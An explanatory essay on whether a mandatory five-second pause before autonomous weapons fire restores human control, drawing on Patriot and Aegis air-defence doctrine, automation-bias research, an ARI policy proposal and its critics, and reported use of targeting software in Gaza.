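# Mandatory pauses before autonomous weapons fire, and whether they restore human control

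## What a pause before firing changes

A mandatory pause is a required minimum time between a weapon system's recommendation to use lethal force and the shot. During the pause, the person supervising the weapon can look at the target again, ask somebody about it or call off the attack. US law sets no such minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, wants Congress to create one, and ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes five seconds, with exceptions. The concern is that someone with only an instant to accept or refuse a computer's advice will tend to accept it, which would make human control merely nominal.

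Whether a few seconds can fix that depends on what can happen during them, and air defence offers the best evidence. Air-defence crews have worked for decades with weapons that can select a target and fire at it without a person pulling a trigger. The most closely studied is the Patriot, a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army first fielded in January 1984. Its crews can make the decision to fire themselves or leave it to the computer. Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne system, offers a similar choice.

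### One engagement, step by step

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a set of launchers and a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station. According to AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, the station's crew consists of a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist. The radar finds and follows objects and guides the missiles. The crew judges whether the battery can engage a given object.

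The U.S. Army's December 2020 field manual *FM 3-01* lists the steps of an engagement, starting with detection, when a sensor picks up an object of possible military interest. The radar then follows the object and records its successive positions. This record, with the speed and identity the system assigns to the object, is the track. New radar returns refine the track, so it is usually better evidence after twenty seconds than after two.

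Next the crew needs to know whose object it is. The system sends out a coded radio query, IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly jet's transponder may be faulty. Even so, the Army's manual lists the lack of a proper friendly code among the grounds on which commanders may declare an aircraft hostile. A crew that gets no reply can check other sources. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) mention the track's flight history and AWACS, the airborne radar aircraft that survey a wide area, with the proviso "if functioning".

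The system also has to classify the object, for example as an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. Army doctrine separates classification from identification, which sorts friend from foe, but in practice the first can determine the second. Under the manual's criteria, ballistic missiles generally count as hostile, so an aircraft that the software labels a ballistic missile would too. Other missile labels are also dangerous. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself.

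The system then estimates what the object is heading for and when it will arrive, assigns a launcher to it, and recommends engaging. A mandatory pause would start at that recommendation. There is a latest useful moment to fire, because the interceptor has to reach the object before the object is close enough to do damage.

The decision window, meaning the time in which a person can still change whether the weapon fires, has closed by launch, but the operator still has some chance to undo a mistake. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, notes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight. The Army's "hold fire" order requires a unit to keep missiles already in the air from intercepting, where that is technically possible, whereas "cease fire" lets them fly on.

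### Where the person acts

In approval mode, the weapon fires only if a person approves. Patriot crews call this semi-automatic mode, and the more common term is a human in the loop. In veto mode, the weapon fires unless a person stops it. Patriot crews call this automatic mode, and the more common term is a human on the loop.

| | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| If the person does nothing | The weapon does not fire | The weapon fires |
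| What the person does to prevent a wrong shot | Refuses, or gives no answer | Notices the error and stops the launch in time |
| Where a mandatory pause sits | Between the recommendation and the moment a yes takes effect | Between the system's selection of the target and the automatic launch |
| What the pause alters | It rules out a very fast yes | It lengthens the time for a no |

In approval mode, the pause makes a difference less often than one might expect. If the rule requires five seconds, an operator who would have studied the track for eight seconds before approving notices no change. An operator who would have approved after one second gets four more, and the effect of the pause depends on how the operator uses them.

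In veto mode, the same rule can give operators time to intervene where they had almost none. Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode for having few "decision leverage points", where operators can influence an engagement in progress, and a pause would add one. The Army has an "engage hold" order that blocks automatic engagement of a single specified target, but its main use is to avoid firing twice at the same target, and someone has to identify the suspect track before giving the order. A pause in veto mode delays the launch, but the system still fires if the operator does nothing.

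In both modes, the pause has to fit between the recommendation and the last useful moment to fire. A jet at 900 kilometres an hour covers 1.25 kilometres in five seconds. According to the MIT slides, an Iraqi Al Samoud missile is in flight for three to four minutes and an Al Hussein for six to seven, and a crew has only the time that remains after detection and tracking.

The names of the modes can also mislead people about which steps a human has checked. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot and Aegis function by function. In both systems, identification and firing are separate settings, so a crew can let the computer identify tracks and still approve every shot by hand. The person approving the shot may then be relying on a label that no human has checked, and the seconds before approval may be the only chance to check it.

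### Why a person may not use the time

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two errors. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong direction from the machine, as when an operator approves fire on an airliner that the display shows as hostile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an attacker gets through because the software never marked it as a threat. Most wrong shots are errors of commission. The distinction is somewhat less clear in veto mode, where a crew can follow the machine's mistake by failing to stop the engagement.

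Researchers do not agree on where automation bias ends and complacency begins. Complacency is, roughly, a failure to monitor the machine closely enough. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) notes that the literature has usually treated the two separately, and finds complacency when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues limit automation bias to incorrect advice and treat missing advice as a different problem. Kahn and colleagues count both as automation bias. Some of this disagreement is only about vocabulary, but the causes also differ, which matters for a pause. Given five extra seconds, an operator who trusts the label too much may just wait for the button to work, while one with too much to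 do may turn to another track.

Loss of vigilance, a separate problem, is the decline of attention over long stretches in which nothing happens. The general who asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into Patriot's 2003 accidents, quoted by Hawley, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A mandatory pause starts when the recommendation appears, so it cannot restore attention lost over the previous hours. In veto mode, an operator who has stopped watching may let the pause run out without knowing it had begun.

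The operator needs situation awareness at that moment. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, takes the standard definition from Endsley, Bolte and Jones: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* stresses that each level depends on the one before, so someone who has not finished perceiving cannot properly comprehend, let alone project. For example, a track may be descending towards an air base without having answered the IFF query. The operator perceives its height, its speed and the missing reply, comprehends that it lies on the route friendly aircraft use to come home, and projects that it will land.

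Operators who have been controlling the engagement by hand may already understand most of the situation when the recommendation arrives, while those who have been monitoring a machine may understand little of it. Hawley reports considerable evidence that operators who have been monitoring are slower to detect an abnormal situation and slower to regain control once they have. Two crews under the same five-second rule can therefore start the pause with very different levels of understanding.

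### What counts as control

An operator could spend an entire pause at the console and still lack meaningful human control over the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace that phrase to a 2013 report on British policy by the campaign group Article 36. By May 2014 it was a major theme when states met to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Horowitz and Scharre's own version has three components: the operator makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon; the operator knows enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operator's training, make effective control possible.

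The dispute is partly about what the phrase is for. Horowitz and Scharre describe one camp that treats it as a design principle for ensuring that weapons can comply with the existing laws of war. Another camp treats it as a separate legal requirement, so a weapon could obey every existing rule and still be unlawful because no human had enough control over what it did. This second camp worries that nobody would be held accountable for a machine's mistake, and that killing requires a moral judgement that a person should make even if a machine could make it correctly.

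The dispute is also about how much control is enough. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who has only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy beyond visual range. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control. If they are right, a person can have control despite a short decision window, and by the same reasoning a longer window is not enough to guarantee it. Extra seconds mostly affect whether the decision is informed and conscious, and do not improve training or design.

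Official wording has done little to settle what counts as human control. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Automated air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", a term Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) suggests asking whether control is mindful. It gives an example of how a weapon's interface could help, by making the user pause before approving an attack to check through other sources that no civilians were near the target.

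### Three ways a pause can prevent a wrong shot

If the machine's recommendation is wrong, a pause only delays the error unless something changes before launch. Such a change can happen in three ways.

A pause gives the operator time to deliberate, which means reconsidering what the screen already shows, for instance that a supposed missile is flying at the speed of an aircraft. Deliberation works if the contradicting evidence is there, and if the operator knows enough to recognise it and is inclined to doubt the machine. Automation bias makes operators less inclined to doubt it, as does training that teaches them to trust the system. A required cross-check of the kind the Bulletin article describes is meant to make operators deliberate, whereas a delay alone only gives them time to.

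During a pause, the sensors can collect new evidence. The track may turn, climb or slow, or a second IFF query may get a reply when the first did not. This can help even if the operator does no thinking, because the software may revise its own classification and withdraw the recommendation. The weapon is then more accurate, but the human has no more control over it. A few seconds may be enough for a radar glitch to clear up, but a pause won't fix a dead transponder. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in the 2003 Iraq war and found that Mode IV, the military IFF system then in use, had "performed very poorly", and that training exercises had shown the same weakness before.

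A pause also allows outside contact, in which someone beyond the crew steps in. A headquarters with a better picture may order the battery to hold fire, or the crew may ask AWACS about the track and learn that it is friendly. The likelihood of this depends on how the force divides authority. Under what the Army calls centralized control, a higher echelon must authorise each engagement, so outside contact is already built in. Under decentralized control, the higher echelon watches and intervenes by exception. The Army uses "autonomous operations" to mean that a unit has lost all communication with its headquarters and its commander decides alone; the term does not refer to computers. A pause of any length brings such a unit no outside help. Help can be limited even when the radios work. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with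 its battalion headquarters as its closest connection, and that in some cases in 2003 even this link was weak.

Deliberation, fresh evidence and outside contact take different amounts of time. An operator who already understands the scene may need only a moment for a second look, whereas a question to headquarters has to reach somebody who knows the answer, and the reply has to come back. A rule that prescribes a number of seconds guarantees only the delay. Which of the three does that delay secure, and under what conditions?

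## The case for a minimum decision window of five seconds

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has made the fullest argument that a few seconds would achieve something. She wrote *Hands on the Trigger*, which ARI published on 29 April 2026, and a later article, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. She argues that an operator with much less than five seconds cannot judge at all, so the law should rule out any shorter window unless someone has justified it. She does not promise that an operator with five seconds will judge well.

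The ARI article begins with a hypothetical case. An intelligence officer on a destroyer in the South China Sea sees a recommendation to strike a fast attack craft closing on the carrier group. The targeting software gives a confidence score of 94 per cent, and she can authorise the strike at once. She has time to read the score but not to ask what accounts for the other six per cent, whether the radio emitter that the software matched to the craft is really on board, or whether the training data included this type of hull from this angle. She approves the strike, and the system logs it as a human decision.

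Five seconds might be enough for such an officer to think of one of those questions, but getting an answer would usually take longer. The pause would help her mainly by giving her a reason to withhold approval while somebody finds out, and she would have to be willing to do that.

### The terms

The rule would require at least five seconds between the machine's recommendation and the engagement. It would cover lethal decisions about people and platforms (vehicles, ships, aircraft) where the engagement is not time-critical.

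Viteznik would exempt some defensive systems from the minimum entirely. Her clearest examples are active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which shield armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. She also names the guns and interceptors that stop rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds within seconds of radar detection. She argues that physics limits the time available in these cases, and that the target is a projectile already in flight.

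For everything else, an operational commander could waive the five seconds on grounds of mission necessity, but would have to notify Congress. *Hands on the Trigger* models this on the notifications Congress already receives about nuclear posture, cyber operations and covert action. Viteznik does not specify how soon Congress would have to be notified or how long a waiver would last.

Five seconds is a minimum, so services, commanders and rules of engagement could require more. Viteznik suggests longer windows when a strike would be hard to reverse, many civilians are nearby, or the type of target is especially ambiguous.

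Along with the minimum window, Viteznik proposes that developers be required to show, before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system, that the system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A standard document would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the developer validated the system, its known failures, and the uses it is not certified for. She argues that design choices largely determine how much oversight is possible, and that operators cannot undo those choices in combat.

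### From automation bias to a legal floor

The argument starts with errors in machine-learning software. Patriot and Aegis follow rules that programmers wrote, so engineers can work out afterwards why a system made a mistake. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from examples, and they can give wrong answers with high confidence about anything the examples did not cover. Viteznik gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance imagery. Its image-recognition software had been trained on Middle Eastern data, mostly from the American years in Afghanistan, and when Russia first invaded Ukraine it was little use for following refugee movements until it had new satellite images of the country. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system identify it as a speed-limit sign.

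Since the software may not flag such errors, Viteznik wants a person to be able to catch them. Most people would still recognise a stop sign with tape on it. But she accepts that an operator could not detect in real time that an enemy had corrupted the training data, so no pause would help in that case. Her case for certification before purchase is strongest for errors of this second kind.

Viteznik argues that automation bias gets worse as the time to decide gets shorter, citing a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision aids and a 2012 review by Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. In her account, hurried operators check less and accept more, so a supervisor in veto mode ends up approving what the machine does, whatever doctrine says about the supervisor's role. The case for a legal minimum also assumes that giving operators more time reverses this effect,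 at least over a range of a few seconds. That is an empirical question, and hurry may not be the only reason people defer to machines.

Viteznik's strongest argument holds whatever the size of that effect. Operators, however well trained and sceptical, cannot use their training if the weapon fires before they have taken in what is on the screen. Time is therefore necessary for judgement. She says explicitly that it is not sufficient, and that operators also need training, an interface that shows the basis for the recommendation, and commanders who expect them to scrutinise it.

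The claim is hard to refute because it is so modest. She already says that time alone does not secure judgement, so evidence that operators with plenty of time still defer to the machine would not contradict it. But that modesty also limits what the claim can support. If training and interfaces are poor, operators may get five seconds and still approve the same wrong shots. A necessary condition is worth enacting if the other conditions are already in place, or if the law is likely to bring them about too. It is at least easier to write a number of seconds into a statute than a sceptical command culture.

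Viteznik also wants to shift the burden of justification. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". She argues that an operator who has merely scanned a recommendation could satisfy that wording, and so could a system that acts on its own recommendation without anybody's approval. The *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which Americans for Responsible Innovation and two allied groups sent to the armed services committees about the annual defence bill, adds that the directive can change at any time without a vote in Congress. Under a statutory floor, approval mode would be the default, and anyone who wanted a weapon to fire with no human decision would need an exclusion or a waiver with somebody's name on it.

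This part of the case would hold even if five seconds were the wrong number, because it rests on the default and the notice to Congress. It does require more than a delay, since a weapon in veto mode could wait out the minimum and fire without anyone approving the shot. Viteznik writes of a "human decision window" and says the proposal would constrain fully autonomous functions to semi-autonomous ones, so she evidently means that a person must decide. Congress would have to write that requirement into the law separately from the number.

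Viteznik finally argues that a five-second minimum would have few drawbacks. She draws on Paul Scharre, who argued in 2016 that many weapons could keep a human in the loop without losing much time. Homing missiles and torpedoes already steer themselves after launch, so the person only has to authorise the target. Viteznik adds that US forces already work with delays because data often reach the front line late or through poor connections. She also notes that Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a window in the "low single-digit seconds".

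That last comparison shows that a short human window is compatible with fast weapons. But if a supervisor now has two or three seconds, a five-second minimum would lengthen the engagement. For a crew facing a missile, the rule imposes little burden only if an exclusion or a waiver applies. The claim that the minimum imposes little burden therefore depends largely on whether the exceptions cover the urgent cases and only those.

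Viteznik also thinks a minimum window will become harder to impose over time. Weapons programmes gain political supporters once they are funded, forces come to depend on the systems they have, and doctrine adapts to what those systems can do. Designers can meet the requirement now, but meeting it later would require a costly refit. This is a reason for Congress to act early on whatever rule it prefers, including one without a fixed number of seconds.

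### Where the numbers come from

Viteznik calls five seconds a policy floor and denies that it is arbitrary. She relies on research on drivers who take back control from automated cars, in particular a 2017 laboratory study by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter. She also relies on a 2011 Canadian report by David Bryant and David Smith on aids that help soldiers tell friend from foe, and on Hawley's account of the Patriot shootdowns.

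| Seconds | What Viteznik takes the number to mean | Where she gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Below this, people cannot build even minimal situation awareness | The driving research |
| 5 | The proposed legal minimum | Her own choice, midway between three and seven |
| 7 | Beyond this, more time adds progressively less understanding | The driving research |
| 10, in the paper | At or below this, the difference between automatic and manual modes loses its meaning | Hawley's account of Patriot in 2003 |
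| 10, in the article | Beyond this, waiting can have real costs | The combat-identification research |

No experiment in this list tested a five-second pause before a weapon fired. Viteznik chose a number between two others. Her paper puts it at the lower edge of the range in which judgement is possible, while her article puts it in the middle of the band. Because there is little research on weapons operators, she used research on drivers, whom she calls a close civilian analogue. But a driver looking up at a road sees a familiar scene, while an operator at a radar console has to read symbols and labels, so the true minimum for operators could well be different.

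The article uses ten seconds as an upper limit because Bryant and Smith found that soldiers identified targets less well when position information arrived about ten seconds late. But receiving information late is different from taking longer to look at current information. An operator whose radar picture keeps updating during a pause still has current data, so the finding is little evidence of how much harm a ten-second pause would do.

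*Hands on the Trigger*, by contrast, says that an operator with ten seconds or less "cannot cognitively process and override a recommendation". Taken literally, that would make a five-second window useless.

Viteznik's two figures measure different intervals, which partly resolves the problem. Her disputed ten-second figure for the Tornado runs from detection of the aircraft to the missile's impact. Her five seconds would run from the recommendation to the launch, leaving out the tracking beforehand and the missile's flight afterwards. An engagement with a real five-second decision window would normally last longer than ten seconds in total. However, the paper does not separate these intervals, so the Patriot figure cannot show how long the crew had to decide, or how much longer it needed.

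### What ARI concedes

In the ARI article, Viteznik uses the Tornado case to show how quickly a trained operator can reach the point where overriding the machine is no longer realistic. She writes that the case "does not prove that five seconds would have prevented the incident". A five-second minimum would not fix the problem, she says, but could make a fix possible.

The exclusions are a larger concession than they look. Viteznik would allow no delay for incoming missiles, and the software had misidentified the Tornado as one. If the exclusion depended on the software's classification, the error would have removed the crew's five seconds. If it covered Patriot as a whole, the rule would not have applied to the battery. Only a rule that applied to Patriot even when the software classified the target as a missile would have given the crew more time, and it would also have slowed their response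 to real missiles.

She also concedes that a five-second floor "will be a disadvantage" for American forces if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed. She would keep the delay short and the exceptions available, so that the disadvantage falls where time matters least. She does not estimate how large the disadvantage would be, or explain what Congress should do if commanders come to need waivers routinely, which an arms race in speed would make likely.

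### Others who ask for time

The proposal most similar to ARI's appeared one day earlier, in Europe. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters and Conradie (2026) propose "time-buffer protocols" that would prevent anyone from acting on an AI-generated targeting recommendation until a minimum review period had passed, though they do not say how long that period should be. They want the European Parliament and Council to make these protocols binding on member states, along with operator training against automation bias, confidence scores that operators know how to interpret, and access to the system's chain of reasoning. Existing EU law has no obvious place for such a rule because the AI Act excludes military uses.

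Their examples come from lists of ground targets, where the case for delay looks easier to make than in air defence. They argue that urgency did not rule out review in the strike on an Iranian school at the start of the 2026 war, or in the targeting errors they cite from Gaza. In their view, review failed because the organisations were not set up to support it. If they are right, a longer wait would have done little military harm in those cases.

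A five-second rule would change little in these same examples. Küsters and Conradie cite a Guardian report that by 2024 the goal for Maven was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each person. That implies about twenty people working in parallel, each with more than fourteen times ARI's minimum. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) recounts reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000, which is still four times the minimum. ARI's rule could therefore make a difference only in much faster engagements, where its exceptions are most likely to apply. Slower targeting would need longer windows, which ARI's proposal allows but does not require.

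Most advocates of more time do not specify a number. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for "sufficient time for deliberation" in its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), along with an understanding of the system and the setting in which it operates. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, similarly lists training, time, authority and institutional support. Such a standard can adapt to the weapon and the situation, but a commander can claim to have met it after almost any interval. ARI's fixed number avoids that problem but loses the flexibility.

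Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has not always called for a five-second minimum. In their June letter to Congress, sent five weeks after *Hands on the Trigger*, ARI and its coalition partners ask that a human operator approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", but they do not mention five seconds. They may have found it easier to agree on the principle than on a figure, though they give no reason for the omission.

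US Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act on 17 July 2026. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the bill would require a person to oversee or approve any use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon that is meant to kill. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. The bill would exempt missile defence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article proposes building the same kind of cross-check into a weapon's interface, which it calls "cognitive forcing". A second source adds evidence that the first system did not produce, which a pause alone may not do. Checking it would also often take longer than five seconds, so legislators who required it might find a five-second minimum redundant.

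Nobody appears to have published a reply that names ARI. The closest is a response to the House bill by Eric Wesley, a retired lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company. Their article *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire, and has seconds to confirm what the machine has already detected, tracked and classified. They write that the click may "become a ritual". Viteznik makes nearly the same complaint about her officer on the destroyer, but she would lengthen the last moment before the shot. Wesley and Poynton would often put the important human decision earlier, when a commander authorises a system to attack enemy armoured vehicles in a marked-out area for one hour, with confidence thresholds and procedures for aborting. They would still require direct human review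 where a weapon selects people or operates in a populated area.

*Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, goes further, describing late human overrides in combat as the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors because time is short and information incomplete. Viteznik could answer that this is a reason to allow more time. Whether that answer works depends on whether hurry is the main problem with a last-second human check.

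## The case that a few seconds do not amount to control

Critics who doubt that five seconds would give an operator control disagree about what would. Some want much more from the person at the moment of attack, including knowledge of the scene and a real choice about the target. Others think people exercise control mostly earlier, when engineers test a weapon and commanders decide where it may operate and what it may attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on mindful control describes a range of definitions. Advocates of a ban take meaningful control to mean a hand on the trigger, but at its broadest, control might extend to everybody involved in developing and deploying the weapon.

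### Five levels of control

The roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics that belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign. The paper adapts a five-level scale from research on how people supervise machines.

Sharkey starts from psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Deliberation requires attention and memory, so stress or time pressure easily disrupts it, and people fall back on automatic thinking. They stop noticing ambiguity and infer intentions that fit what they already believe, so people loading muckrakes onto a truck may seem to be loading rifles. They favour a computer's suggestions. They also overlook missing evidence, so a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter to someone who has not seen the wolf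 hunting his goats.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini, also ICRAC members, keep Sharkey's scale with slight changes but judge some of the levels differently.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | The default |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | The default |
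| 3 (approval mode) | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Allowed for targets that people chose in planning, or in structured settings where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
| 4 (veto mode) | A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | Unacceptable | May be allowed for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

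Sharkey gives two reasons for rejecting veto mode, in which a weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it. He argues that a short time to veto reinforces automation bias because a hurried supervisor has no time for doubt, and cites Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in Iraq as an example. He also says that attacking by default undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians, under which an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must assume that he is. A mandatory pause would give the supervisor more time, but the weapon would still attack unless someone stopped it.

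Sharkey's objection to approval mode is harder for Americans for Responsible Innovation to answer, because its proposal would make approval mode with a five-second minimum the norm. Sharkey relies on an experiment by M. L. Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. Those who had a single computer recommendation to approve became significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong. One experiment on one task is weak evidence for a general ban on approval mode. But if people err because they have one ready-made answer to accept or reject, a few more seconds will not fix that. A list of alternatives may not fix it either, since Sharkey expects people to take whatever the program ranks first.

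He thinks the operator should be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack and able to notice anything that has changed since the planning. The operator should also think actively about the attack, have enough time to consider whether it is necessary and whom else it might hurt, and be able to call it off quickly. It is hard to see how anybody could do all that in five seconds without having already followed the scene for some time.

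Taken literally, Sharkey's standard would forbid the veto mode of weapons that few people want to ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the examples of Phalanx, the American close-in gun system, and Israel's Iron Dome. They think a single standard for all weapons will be either too strict or too lax, and propose rules that depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it behaves. A weapon that loiters, learns or moves in a swarm would need more human control, because its behaviour is harder to predict.

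Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal is a little like ARI's, in that both have a strict default and exceptions for defence against incoming projectiles. But by default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would have a person choose the target, whereas ARI would have a person review the machine's choice for at least five seconds.

### Air defence as a precedent

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence has already lowered the standard for human control. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems, a type of weapon that at least 89 militaries use. They also studied five cases in which crews shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, including the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

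In their account, human control has become meaningless in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding. Control has also come to mean less over the decades, as militaries automated one task after another. Operators who once controlled the engagement now supervise it, and their role is both minimal and "impossibly complex" because they do little, yet are expected to catch the errors of a system they may barely be able to follow. Hawley made much the same complaint about Patriot's crews.

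Bode and Watts think militaries have come to treat this arrangement as appropriate, though no government has announced it as policy. They worry that this unspoken norm will undercut diplomats' efforts to agree on a standard of human control, because military practice will already have set one.

Their evidence comes from open sources, and they chose their five cases because something had gone wrong. So the cases can show how nominal supervision fails, but not how often operators stop a bad shot. An unspoken norm is also hard to prove, although the spread of similar systems to many countries makes it plausible.

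Their argument suggests a danger in the statutory minimum that ARI proposed five years later. If the law names five seconds, a contractor or commander may cite the pause as proof that a person was in control. The figure Viteznik means as a minimum could then be treated as the definition of human control.

Bode and Watts would write different conditions into international law. Operators would have to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, such as misclassifying tracks. They would also have to understand the situation and be able to scrutinise the machine's choices rather than simply trust them. None of these conditions sets a length of time, though an operator needs time to meet at least the last two. Bode and Watts also warn that strict training is necessary but "not a panacea", so they do not think these conditions would make supervision reliable in every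 case.

### Twenty seconds for each target

Approval mode can fail in the same way even when no weapon is waiting to fire. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) examine decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions but formally leave the decision to a person. They distinguish situations where time is inherently short from those where an organisation creates the shortage.

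Amoroso and colleagues give nuclear early warning as an example of a natural shortage of time, since a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. They doubt that faster detection by AI would give leaders more time to think, as some people hope, because leaders would have to check the machine, and that may take up all the time saved. A system with an excellent average record can still raise a rare false alarm or make mistakes that no person would make, and its reasoning may be too opaque to examine quickly.

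Their example of a shortage that superiors create is the Israeli army's reported use in Gaza of Lavender, which Fortune (2024) described as an AI-based system for identifying people to assassinate. The Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published an investigation of Lavender on 3 April 2024. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who, according to Common Dreams, had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets during the war.

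According to Longreads' summary, *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had picked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source called the officers a "rubber stamp" and said they normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Amoroso and colleagues add that the officers did this even though the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

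Israel's army, the IDF, rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether somebody is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and also require an individual assessment of each strike's military advantage and expected harm to civilians.

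The two accounts conflict less than they seem, because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) calls them "at least partially consonant". The army's reply also gives no figure for how long analysts spent on a target. Even so, the 20-second figure rests on anonymous testimony, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

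If the officers' account is accurate, their reviews lasted four times as long as ARI's minimum and established only the target's sex. A one-minute minimum might have changed little, since the officers had no duty to look any further. An earlier +972 investigation in 2023 quoted a source in the army's targeting division who said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Officers under that sort of pressure would have reason to spend any extra time on the next name.

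Amoroso and colleagues offer other explanations for deference to the machine that have little to do with time pressure. An officer who wrongly overrides the machine will be blamed personally, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. Subordinates copy the lenient attitude of their superiors. The machine's list also anchors people's own judgements, which end up closer to it than they otherwise would. Amoroso and colleagues call the result a "procedural façade of control".

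They do, however, recommend designing systems to slow down high-stakes judgements, along with allocating responsibility clearly and training people to be sceptical. Lavender is also an imperfect test of a five-second rule for weapons. Working out whether a named man belongs to Hamas's armed wing takes records and intelligence, while an operator who suspects that a "missile" is really a jet may only need to check its speed again. The case is better evidence that reviewers need a reason to look than that any particular number of seconds is too few.

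### Control before the weapon is launched

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues in the journal Ethics and Information Technology that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is supervising it. He is writing about "off-the-loop" systems, which no person can guide or override after launch.

Human Rights Watch has said that people should control individual attacks as well as overall operations. Wood replies that this stricter standard would forbid anti-missile and active protection systems, many of which have to work without waiting for a person. It would also cast doubt on much older weapons, since a soldier who lays an anti-tank mine or fires long-range artillery cannot control what happens at the moment of impact either. Wood calls such a standard a "ban in disguise".

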